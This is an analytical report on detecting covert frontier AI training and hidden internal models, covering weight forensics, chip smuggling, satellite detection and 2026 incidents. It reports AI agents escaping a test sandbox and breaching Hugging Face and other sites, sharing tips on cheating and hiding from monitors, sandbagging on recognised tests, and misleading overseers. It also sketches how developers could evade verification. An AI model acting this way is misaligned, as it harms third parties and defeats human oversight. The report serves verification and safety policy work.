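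If the result for V4-Flash holds up, it shows that a Blackwell chip generated the model's starting values. Generating those values takes very little computing compared with the training that follows. DeepSeek could have started the model on one set of chips and trained it on another, and Huawei's statement about its own chips could also be true. But it would be odd to rent Blackwell chips just to generate random numbers, so the result makes Blackwell training considerably more likely. DePue describes the result as supporting that conclusion but not proving it.

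Proof of Blackwell training would also not settle whether anyone broke the law, because the weights contain no record of where the chips were or who owned them. Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia or elsewhere and use them remotely. China Money Network quotes the investor Stephen Wu as saying that the American controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it. But Kasanmascheff notes that exporters may also need a licence to send chips to a Chinese-owned company outside China. A developer that lawfully rented its chips could therefore publish the same weights, after the same training, as one that used smuggled chips.

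DePue's method is even less useful for checking whether training broke a compute limit. To estimate how many chips each run needed, he starts from the formula above, using the developers' own token counts where they disclosed them, and then assumes how long the run lasted and how efficiently the chips worked. His estimate for V4-Flash ranges from 250 to 4,500 chips. His best estimates for the five training runs add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 chips, but Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* gives a total of around 12,000 from the same investigation. According to The Vanguard, the researchers have said they are not confident in these figures.

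The method may also become less useful now that developers know about it. A developer could fill the unused rows with new random numbers before publishing the weights, which would be much easier than redesigning a car's exhaust system. Some trained weights still bear a fainter statistical resemblance to their starting values, which would be harder to remove without damaging the model. A developer that sells only the model's answers would not need to remove either trace, because the method requires the weights.

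### Where did the model learn its answers?

A model's origin can matter as much as the chips used to train it. A developer might secretly build on another company's weights or train its model to imitate another company's model (distillation).

Descent from published weights is the easier of the two to establish. According to slides by USC INK Lab, a university research group, the directions of a model's weights change little during further training, so a further-trained copy still resembles the original. Traces of a model's starting values can also survive training and provide another clue. DePue found that two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro, share a seed, and he suggests that the second may be a further-trained version of the first. An authority enforcing a compute limit would want to know whether it is, because a company could present a long training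 run as two shorter ones. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) recommends combining such technical checks with disclosure, on the grounds that a publisher's home country does not establish whether its model is technically independent of others.

Distillation is harder to prove from the model. The official who spoke to Reuters also alleged that DeepSeek's new model probably relied on distilling American ones, as OpenAI and Anthropic had claimed before. DeepSeek has said that it did not intentionally use synthetic data generated by OpenAI. An outsider could look for shared mistakes or turns of phrase, but the web contains so much ChatGPT output that any developer collecting web pages will pick some up. Similar answers are therefore compatible with DeepSeek's denial. The American companies may have better evidence in their own records of who sent them unusually large numbers of questions,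 but that evidence does not come from examining DeepSeek's product.

Distillation also makes training compute harder to judge. A student model can acquire abilities that took its teacher far more compute to learn, and the formula counts only the student's training. The USC slides call it an open question whether anyone can infer from open weights how a developer trained the model.

### Testing for gains that nobody can explain

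In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) proposes a way to use a model's abilities as evidence without estimating its compute. His 28 possible ways to verify an international halt to AI development include having outsiders evaluate models for unexplained gains in capability. The agreement he considers would restrict both compute and research into better methods. If everyone complied, new models should be no more capable than old ones, so an improvement would suggest that someone had broken one of these restrictions.

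When a law limits only compute, a developer can attribute a surprising result to more efficient methods. Scher's agreement would avoid much of this problem, because finding better methods would also be a violation. The authority could start asking questions without knowing which restriction the developer had broken.

Even if an authority could test the model, it would have trouble telling whether the training broke the rules. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than eight H100-equivalents of computing capacity. An improvement in a model's abilities could therefore come from a huge secret training run or from a handful of people with a few machines. Scher adds that researchers have no strong basis for predicting how a given amount of compute or data will affect a model's abilities.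 He concludes that test results can only show that an authority should investigate further, which is roughly what the road tests of Volkswagen's cars did.

Scher also says that the evaluators need access to the model, so the mechanism "cannot function when development is entirely secret". It could work before a model goes on sale if the authority had a right to early access, but only for models the authority knows about. For this reason he lists it among the tools for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves. For covert projects he has more confidence in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

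Even with access, the tests may mislead. Scher warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and that evaluators lack methods robust to this, citing 2026 documents from Anthropic and Meta. This becomes a problem if a model that recognises a test then performs worse than it could, either because its developer trained it to or as an accidental effect of training. The result would resemble that of a defeat device, though nobody need have written code to produce it.

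Suppose a model can solve 80% of a set of hard problems but drops to 40% on problems it recognises as a test. If it recognises half of them, it will score 60%. If the best model from before the halt also scored 60%, the evaluators will report no gain. They may not notice anything wrong, because 60% is an ordinary score.

Selling the model would help show that its training broke the rules. Millions of customers would ask it to do real work, and some of them would come across abilities it had not shown in tests. If the developer published the weights, researchers could also train the model further to draw out hidden abilities. A developer that kept the model in-house would avoid both risks. Still, neither customers nor researchers would be certain to find these abilities, and Scher notes that nobody can yet establish an upper bound on what a model can do.

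### The wording of the rule

For five kinds of rule, the evidence from a published model comes out as follows.

| What the rule limits | What a published model can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | A demonstrated forbidden ability | Abilities that the tests failed to bring out |
| Number of parameters | The exact number | Nothing of importance |
| Training compute | Active parameters, and a very rough range from ability | Tokens, abandoned runs and the efficiency of the methods |
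| Which chips the developer may use | Sometimes, the type of chip that set the starting values | Which chips did the training, where they were and who owned them |
| Imitation of another company's model | Similar answers | Whether the similarity was deliberate |

If the rules limit what a model can do, customers can partly check compliance by testing it. A customer who gets the model to do something forbidden has shown a violation, even without access to the weights. But a model that fails the test may lack the capability or may be hiding it.

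A model's parameter count is the easiest thing to check, but limiting it would be a poor substitute for limiting compute. Within months, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash matched a model with at least three times as many active parameters, and a developer could get around a size limit by training a smaller model on more text. A rule can be easier to enforce if it limits something visible in the product, but that feature may have little to do with how dangerous the model is.

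It is hard to tell from a model whether its training exceeded a compute limit. If a developer used three times the allowed compute and then sold the model, its customers would have no reliable way to know. Keeping the model private would mainly help the developer avoid questions about how it had built something so good.

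## Can a developer use a model it never sells without being noticed?

A developer could probably use a hidden model for internal research for years without outsiders noticing. A model that did anything on other people's computers would be harder to hide. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) intruded on several outside systems, and somebody usually noticed eventually. But outsiders often couldn't tell whose agents they were, and most of what the public learned about the models came from their developers.

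A developer has to use a hidden model to recover the cost of training it. Its main uses differ in what outsiders can see.

| Use | What outsiders can see | What could connect it to a hidden model |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on other people's computers | Logs, messages and damage | Server addresses, or the developer's own records |
| Publishing discoveries | The discovery | More good results than the staff could plausibly produce |
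| Trading | Orders and profits | An investigation into how the firm knew so much |
| Improving a product for sale | What the product can do | A comparison with the hidden model, if somebody finds it |
| Research inside the company | Nothing directly | Employees, or an accident |

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had a large model that it never meant to release, and the public learned of it in July 2026 because agents running on it broke into another company. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells. Only a few staff used it, for internal research. OpenAI was testing the model's hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents got out on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models. Some agents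 running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the attack. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack. It did not know which model the agents ran on, but suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an openly published model without any. The model that carried out most of the attack was neither, and the company did not mention the possibility of a model available only within its developer.

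OpenAI took longer to understand what had happened. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected its own data. Two days later an alarm alerted it to strange activity in its own systems. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, so the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI named itself publicly on 21 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack five days earlier without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

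It is hard to say whether Hugging Face would have identified OpenAI without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face's investigators had already come across the address of an OpenAI server, and the company had reported the attack to law enforcement, so staying silent might have delayed OpenAI's identification by only a few weeks. A covert developer would try to leave no such address behind, but its precautions might fail, as OpenAI's did when it tried to keep the agents off the internet altogether.

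OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alarm went off, and the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal server, and testing resumed two days later. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported these failures on 26 August, when OpenAI published its account. Outsiders had no way of knowing about the trouble while it stayed inside the company.

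Details of the model also came out slowly. OpenAI first called it a "pre-release model", which suggested that it would eventually go on sale. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company changed this a week later to "an internal-only prototype". The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol's scale, which an authority enforcing a limit on training compute would want first, appeared in the August report, nearly six weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure.

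Outside investigators saw some of the evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board and that about 700 of those had joined the attack. OpenAI invited them, decided which dates they could investigate, and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They studied how the agents had behaved, not how much compute had gone into the model. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, which would include tracing the behaviour to particular training runs, could take weeks or months.

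### Traces that were hard to assign

Hugging Face had its answer within days, but in other cases people saw the agents' activity and didn't know what it was. In May, OpenAI's agents began posting on DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers, where they exchanged tips on cheating and on hiding their behaviour from human monitors. A moderator discovered the posts in June and started deleting them, according to SiliconANGLE. SecurityWeek says the takeover went unnoticed for three months, presumably meaning that nobody outside OpenAI knew where the posts came from. Fortune (2026) credits the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, with finding more than 15,000 edits by agents. Reuters reported the story on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged it. The company may have known earlier, since SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI employees began visiting the wiki after the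 posts stopped.

The research lab Transluce found that agents had made crude attempts to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. It told the Canadian government on 28 September. The attempts resembled others that Transluce had attributed to OpenAI's agents, but the lab could not confidently link them to the company, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

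Even a long exchange with AI agents may not reveal which model they run on. In October about 40 agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing models. Epoch noticed, opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff, and received 487 messages in three hours. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, Epoch could not confirm for itself which model had written them. It learned from Trajectory Labs, the company that had been experimenting with the agents, that they ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch knew that model existed because Google had already announced it, but it would not have known about a hidden model.

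A single small act by a model can easily pass for an ordinary nuisance. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up in spam, and the public learned its origin when Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October.

Developers sometimes learned late what their own models had done. OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, in June, and the company learned of it in August. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. SiliconANGLE describes the targets as two websites and a cybersecurity company. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of these tests to April and reports that one of the models was internal.

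These incidents are imperfect evidence about covert training, because none of the companies was hiding that it trains large models. When agents appeared on a wiki, OpenAI was an obvious suspect and had little to lose by admitting that it owned a powerful model. A covert developer would not be a suspect, and an admission would expose its crime. OpenAI and Anthropic also had little reason to conceal whose agents these were. Their tests left behind server addresses and thousands of public posts, and a developer that feared discovery would be more careful.

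### Leaks and employees

A leak revealed Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, before the company had announced it. Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March that a draft blog post about the model was in a publicly searchable data store. According to Quartz, Fortune reporter Bea Nolan found the data. A Cambridge researcher counted nearly 3,000 unpublished files connected with Anthropic's blog. Anthropic blamed human error in configuring its publishing software. It confirmed that it was testing the model with a few customers and said the model was the most capable it had built.

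The leak confirms that a trivial mistake can expose such a secret. But the document that revealed the model was a draft of its launch announcement. A company that never intends to announce a model has no reason to write such a draft, and it has no early customers either. It would still have internal messages, budgets and test results that could leak, though it would be less likely to keep them in software designed for publishing.

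Employees are a more serious risk. In November 2026, Madison Mills of Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which draws on more than two dozen sources. These sources see a dangerous gap opening between what the models can do and what people can control. Daily Sabah's summary of her report, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, says some of the debate inside the companies is about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources also described how the most advanced internal systems behave, including giving misleading explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them. Outsiders could not have learned this by testing the models on sale.

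More than two dozen people talked to a reporter even though their employers weren't violating any ban on training. A ban would give some employees a stronger reason to talk, but it would also make the company more careful about whom it told. Willison quotes a Reuters report in which four people described resistance inside OpenAI, including from legal advisers, to widening an investigation of its agents' activity. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged the investigation. If the four are right, some employees wanted to know more and were willing to tell a journalist when they met resistance.

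### Discoveries and trades

A published discovery does not necessarily reveal how it was made. In May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Mathematicians can check such a result without knowing who or what produced it. If OpenAI had credited an employee instead, outsiders could not have told from the result alone that the credit was false.

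The same model also published results that OpenAI had not meant to make public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company had it enter a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told it to report its results only on the company's internal Slack, but it followed the contest's rules and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-breaking entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's model.

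OpenAI described the episode on 20 July, at least several weeks after it happened. Until then, people outside the company were already building on the discovery. The method didn't require an unreleased model, because a clever person could also have thought of it.

A large number of discoveries would be harder to explain. Daily Sabah reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems, and that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. If a small company with no known mathematicians did the same, mathematicians would ask how. A company that published one good result a year, or patented one promising drug, would attract much less curiosity. A patent has to explain how to make the drug, but not how the company discovered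 it.

Trading looks better suited to secrecy, because investment firms already hide their methods and nobody finds this strange. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund earned about 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), and its competitors never worked out exactly how. A hidden model would not need to do nearly as well. If it cost $1 billion to train and run, and its owner wanted to recover that in two years from a $10 billion fund, the model would have to add 5 percentage points to the fund's yearly return. Other investors could easily attribute a gain of that size to skill or luck.

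Trading on very good predictions can look like insider trading. If a fund repeatedly bought shares just before good news, regulators might demand its records to find out who had tipped it off, and might discover the model while investigating a different crime. The owner could reduce this risk by trading on small, frequent price movements instead of major announcements, though this would reduce its profit.

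### How much use can a developer afford?

Each outward use of a hidden model brings some benefit and some risk. If a developer uses the model n times, and each use has the same independent chance p of exposing it, then:

$$\text{chance of exposure} = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

The numbers below are invented, since nobody knows the real value of p.

| Chance of exposure per use | After 200 uses | Most uses that keep the total under 10% | Most uses that keep the total under 50% |
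|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 63% | 21 | 138 |
| 0.1% | 18% | 105 | 692 |

At a 0.5% risk of exposure per use, a cautious developer would have to stop after about 20 uses, which might not be enough to pay for the training. It should therefore save the model for the most valuable tasks. If exposure would cost it $1 billion in fines and lost future profits, a use with a 0.5% risk is worthwhile only if it brings in more than $5 million. At 0.1%, the figure falls to $1 million. An authority that can't find the model can still reduce its value to the developer by making exposure more likely or more expensive.

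Exposure also requires somebody to notice the activity, trace it to the developer and then realise that an undeclared model was responsible. If the first step has a 50% chance of happening and each of the others has a 10% chance once the previous step has happened, the chance of exposure is 0.5%. The incidents of 2026 suggest that people notice such activity fairly often but trace it much less often. They provide hardly any evidence about the last step, because the companies supplied that information themselves.

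A developer's uses of the model are unlikely to be independent of one another. They may all pass through the same servers or produce text in the same style, so one mistake could expose many of them. When Transluce studied the Canadian website, for example, it suspected OpenAI because of activity it had already studied elsewhere. Once an authority has identified one use, it can search old logs for others.

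This kind of dependence can help the developer before the first discovery. Suppose that 0.5% is the average of two equally likely risks per use, 0.1% if the developer has hidden its use of the model well and 0.9% if it has made a mistake that it doesn't know about. The chance of exposure after 200 uses is then about 51%, compared with 63% when every use carries a risk of exactly 0.5%. A developer that hasn't been discovered after its first hundred uses also has some reason to think that its risk is the lower one.

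Repeated use can also make a developer easier to notice. A moderator who deletes one strange post may forget it, but a researcher can study the pattern in thousands of them. The formula's result also depends on what counts as one use. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions during the attack. If each had carried an independent 0.1% risk, exposure would have been practically certain, but most belonged to the same few attempts and would have been noticed or missed together. The formula shows how quickly small risks add up, but the 63% figure is not a forecast.

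### A model that only does research

The developer can avoid most of these risks by using the model only for internal research. The model might write code, design experiments and look for better training methods, while the developer sells nothing the model makes and publishes none of its ideas. In the formula, n is then zero or close to it.

OpenAI's internal model is the best available evidence that a developer can use a model it never sells without being noticed. A small group used it, and the public learned of it because its agents attacked another company. If the agents had stayed isolated, the public might never have heard of it. OpenAI also reported that agents running on a second internal model, which it did not intend to release, got into its own systems on 19 July. That model came to light during the investigation of the first.

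But complete isolation makes a model less useful. OpenAI gave some of its agents limited access to the web or to software packages because their work required it. A developer that cut every connection would have to copy in whatever the model needed and might leave it with tasks it could not finish. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents who looked for ways to cheat had usually received impossible tasks, though OpenAI had not known the tasks were impossible when it assigned them. So a developer that isolates its agents too strictly may lead them to look for a way out more often, though it can avoid much of the danger by physically disconnecting the computers.

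Even a disconnected model has human users. Suppose that 30 people know about it and that each has a 2% chance per year of telling the authority or a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them talks is 45% in the first year and 84% over three years. These numbers are also invented, and colleagues influence each other, so the real figure could be much lower in a loyal group. A capable model might also mean the developer needs fewer people. But for purely internal use, employees are probably the authority's best chance of detecting the model, apart from the physical traces of the computing.

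### Would a later product give it away?

Most companies do research so they can eventually sell something. A developer could use a hidden model to find better training methods, then use those methods to train a second model within the legal limit and sell that one. The second model would itself be legal, and outsiders could test it as much as they liked. The question is whether they could tell from its quality that a hidden model had helped produce it.

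That depends on how much the hidden model speeds up research. If it makes progress s times as fast for t years, the developer ends up ahead of where it would otherwise have been by:

$$\text{lead in years} = (s-1) \times t$$

A developer that doubles its research speed for one year gains a one-year lead. If ordinary progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, which is at the low end of the estimates, the new product would look as if its developer had used three times as much compute as it really had. A threefold gap would hardly stand out. The gap between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 was wider by the developers' own figures, and it can be explained without a hidden model.

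A developer that did research at four times the normal speed for two years would gain a six-year lead, and the apparent difference in compute would be more than 700-fold. Good engineers alone would not convincingly explain that. If efficiency improved about 60-fold a year, at the high end of the estimates, even a one-year lead would be conspicuous. But such large speed-ups may be unrealistic, because researchers also need chips and time for experiments, however fast the model produces ideas. A patient developer could also release its improvements gradually, giving up some of its advantage over competitors to make its product look normal.

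Outsiders would have more evidence if the developer used the hidden model's weights or answers to make the product. But to recognise a copy or an imitation, they would have to compare the product with the original, which is hidden. OpenAI has said that the internal model involved in the events of 19 July belongs to the same family as Astra, a model it was preparing for sale. Customers could not have discovered this by testing Astra, because they had no access to the internal model.

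If an informant or an inspector later found the hidden weights, the authority could compare them with the product, and every copy of the product that outsiders held would be potential evidence. This would help most if the developer had published the product's weights. The developer could delete its own files but not other people's copies, just as Volkswagen could not destroy the cars it had sold. The authority would still need to find the hidden model, and by then the developer might have been using it for years.

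## How large must a training run be before its physical traces show?

On public evidence, an outsider with satellite images can usually recognise a data center of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, if nobody has tried to hide it. A site of that size could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in under ten months. The strictest proposed ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, and a site large enough for a run of that size can pass for an ordinary commercial building. A company that already has large lawful data centers could also hide a run inside one of them, leaving no unfamiliar site to find.

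### From operations to megawatts

A chip in a real training run spends part of its time waiting for data from other chips, so it never keeps up its rated speed. DeepSeek's reported figures imply about 35% of that speed. Assume 40%, which is 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for each H100. With C as the training compute and 86,400 seconds in a day, the length of a run is:

$$\text{days} = \frac{C}{4 \times 10^{14} \times \text{number of chips} \times 86{,}400}$$

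| | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10^24 FLOP** | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| **10^25 FLOP** | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| **10^26 FLOP** | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| **10^27 FLOP** | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |
| **Power** | 1 to 1.3 MW | 10 to 13 MW | 100 to 130 MW |
| **Cost of building the site** | $40 to 50 million | $400 to 500 million | $4 to 5 billion |

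The lower power figure comes from Koopmanschap and Barten, who allow about 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents. The upper figure matches the largest site in an Epoch AI database, Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, which has 1,037 MW for the equivalent of 818,000 H100s, or 12.7 MW per 10,000. Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Memphis, has 8.5 MW per 10,000, so a developer with efficient chips could need less power than the table's range.

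The costs are calculated from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which assumes $38 billion for each gigawatt the computers draw, about two thirds of it for servers and networking. Renting is far cheaper for a single run. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1.4 million and one of 10^26 about $140 million. Cost would therefore stop few companies from breaking the strictest limit, but the owner of rented chips knows who used them and for how long.

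A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose requiring owners to register any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. The formula shows why they set the threshold so low. Sixteen H100s would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but 100 would need only 289 days. However, a model that takes several years to train may be out of date before it is finished if other developers keep finding better methods.

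### Counting the chips

An authority could look for hidden training by adding up all the AI chips that manufacturers have sold and subtracting the ones it can locate. Koopmanschap and Barten tried a rough version of this with Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, and they guess that something like a million chips would remain, which gives a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster.

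It is easier to find out who owns AI chips than where they are. In the data they used, the sites that Epoch AI had identified held only 15% of the chips. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is presumably not hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later. The rise from 15% suggests that the earlier figure depended heavily on how much effort had gone into looking.

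The errors in the chip count are too large for subtraction to reveal a missing cluster of 10,000 chips. Such a cluster is 0.05% of 20.2 million, so the count would have to be accurate to about one part in 2,000 to reveal it, and public data are far less accurate than that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies mainly on manufacturers' reported revenue and analysts' estimates. A manufacturer may record a sale when it delivers chips to a company that assembles servers, and what happens to them after that is partly guesswork.

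A government with access to the manufacturers' own records could do much better. Few companies make these chips, and a few customers buy most of them. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The government could check these five thoroughly and spend most of its effort on the remaining 29%. But records only help with chips whose buyers told the truth about their destination.

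### How many chips have already gone missing?

American export controls on advanced AI chips, in force against China since October 2022, provide a test. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. Court cases and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents.

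Epoch AI reached the larger figure in two ways. The first starts from the allegations and asks how much smuggling nobody noticed:

$$\text{smuggled chips} \approx \frac{\text{alleged chips} \times \text{share of allegations that are true}}{\text{share of smuggling that comes to light}}$$

The listed cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If 80% of that is accurate and a quarter of all smuggling becomes known, the total smuggled would be about 900,000. Epoch AI's median estimate by this method is lower, about 530,000, because it also discounts some cases individually.

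Two of those cases make up nearly 90% of the list. In the first, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. Epoch AI counts these servers as 141,000 H100-equivalents, but in the indictment prosecutors state explicitly only that $510 million worth reached China. The second case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites accounted for about 86,000 of them. An authority would attempt the same kind of subtraction, but nobody has proved where the missing chips, roughly 50,000, went. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

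The weakest number in the formula is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI puts it between 10% and 80%, with a middle value of 25% chosen partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. For corporate fraud it cites a detection rate of 33%, presumably the estimate that Dyck, Morse and Zingales drew from the collapse of Arthur Andersen. If so, the best public figure for smuggled chips relies partly on a study of American companies' accounts that are about 25 years old.

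The second route starts inside China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers can look for customers fairly openly. CNAS (2025), an American think tank on security policy, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by their yearly sales. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips. Values near the middle of those ranges, 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips a year. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to about 146,000. Its published figure for 2024, which combines both routes, is 169,000.

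The second method gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, reasonably close to the first. This agreement is reassuring but weak evidence, because both ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap. An analyst at ChinaTalk reached a total of 452,000, also within Epoch AI's range, but the two estimates are not fully independent. He built on an earlier estimate from CNAS, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS too.

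The estimate suggests that hundreds of thousands of chips got past a rule that a powerful government was trying to enforce. But they went to many buyers, often a few hundred at a time, so they do not amount to one hidden cluster. Epoch AI could also count them only because there was a market, with advertisements and brokers willing to talk to reporters. A developer that wanted chips for a forbidden training run would buy them as quietly as it could, and sellers would be quieter too if owning the chips were illegal everywhere.

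Large purchases attract attention. One Chinese order for 2,400 chips, worth $120 million, was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia's staff, yet Epoch AI still lists it among the smuggled chips. Much smaller purchases can also be found. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used government records to identify purchases of at least 56 restricted chips by Chinese universities and research institutes. Public records can reveal a few dozen chips if the buyer has to file them, but tens of thousands may go unrecorded elsewhere.

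People leave evidence as well. Fortune (2026) describes an American case in which prosecutors allege that three people conspired to smuggle chips, and the court records include more than a dozen of their exchanges. But such evidence mostly arrives late. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat offender is easier than intercepting a shipment, and that one arrest can reveal years of earlier deals.

### What satellites look for

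If investigators can't trace the chips, they have to find the building. Epoch AI's analysts look for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. The cooling equipment is the most informative because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. From the number and size of the fans, the analysts can estimate how much heat the equipment removes and therefore how much power the computers use. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit.

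The method has also failed badly in some cases. Epoch AI once misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers show no obvious fans from above, even though one can hold tens of thousands of chips. Amazon did not choose this design to hide anything, and Epoch AI expects it to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

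Koopmanschap and Barten take their detection limit from a classifier that identifies data centers in satellite images, published in 2025 by Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher. It detected every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier could start to fail anywhere in that range. Four is also a small sample, since a method that found half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

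Their account of the cooling equipment gives an independent reason to expect a limit somewhere near there. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits on about 2,000 square metres but usually needs cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building looks odd. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container, and its cooling resembles the packaged air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Sharper images taken from an aircraft would still show ordinary-looking equipment.

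Recognising a data center in a photograph is also much easier than searching the world for one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an authority ran a classifier over a million buildings, five of which were hidden data centers. If the classifier found all five but wrongly flagged 0.5% of the others, the authority would get about 5,000 false alarms, or a thousand for each real site. It would need other evidence to decide which buildings to inspect.

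Epoch AI usually has such evidence. It learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, then searched images of the county and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch's limit for finding unreported sites is considerably higher than Clymer's result suggests. It warns that its database may be missing many data centers below 100 MW, which could add up to a significant amount of computing. The two figures are compatible because Clymer's program only had to classify the buildings it was shown. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise treats satellite images as one independent layer of information, useful for checking data center lists of varying accuracy.

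Satellites offer early warning, which few other methods do. A new data center takes months or years to build, and even free, low-resolution images show cleared land and new roofs. An authority that noticed the construction would have far longer to act than one that waited for the training to begin. This doesn't help if the developer moves its chips into an existing building.

### How many buildings use as much electricity?

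Most shops and offices use much less power at night, while a data center's demand stays high and nearly flat. Chinese grid companies searched for customers with this pattern when they hunted for Bitcoin miners. An authority with access to electricity companies' records could do the same, though it would also find many innocent customers.

| Hidden site | Power | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|
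| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, chemical plants |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centers, large hospitals, hotels, cold stores |
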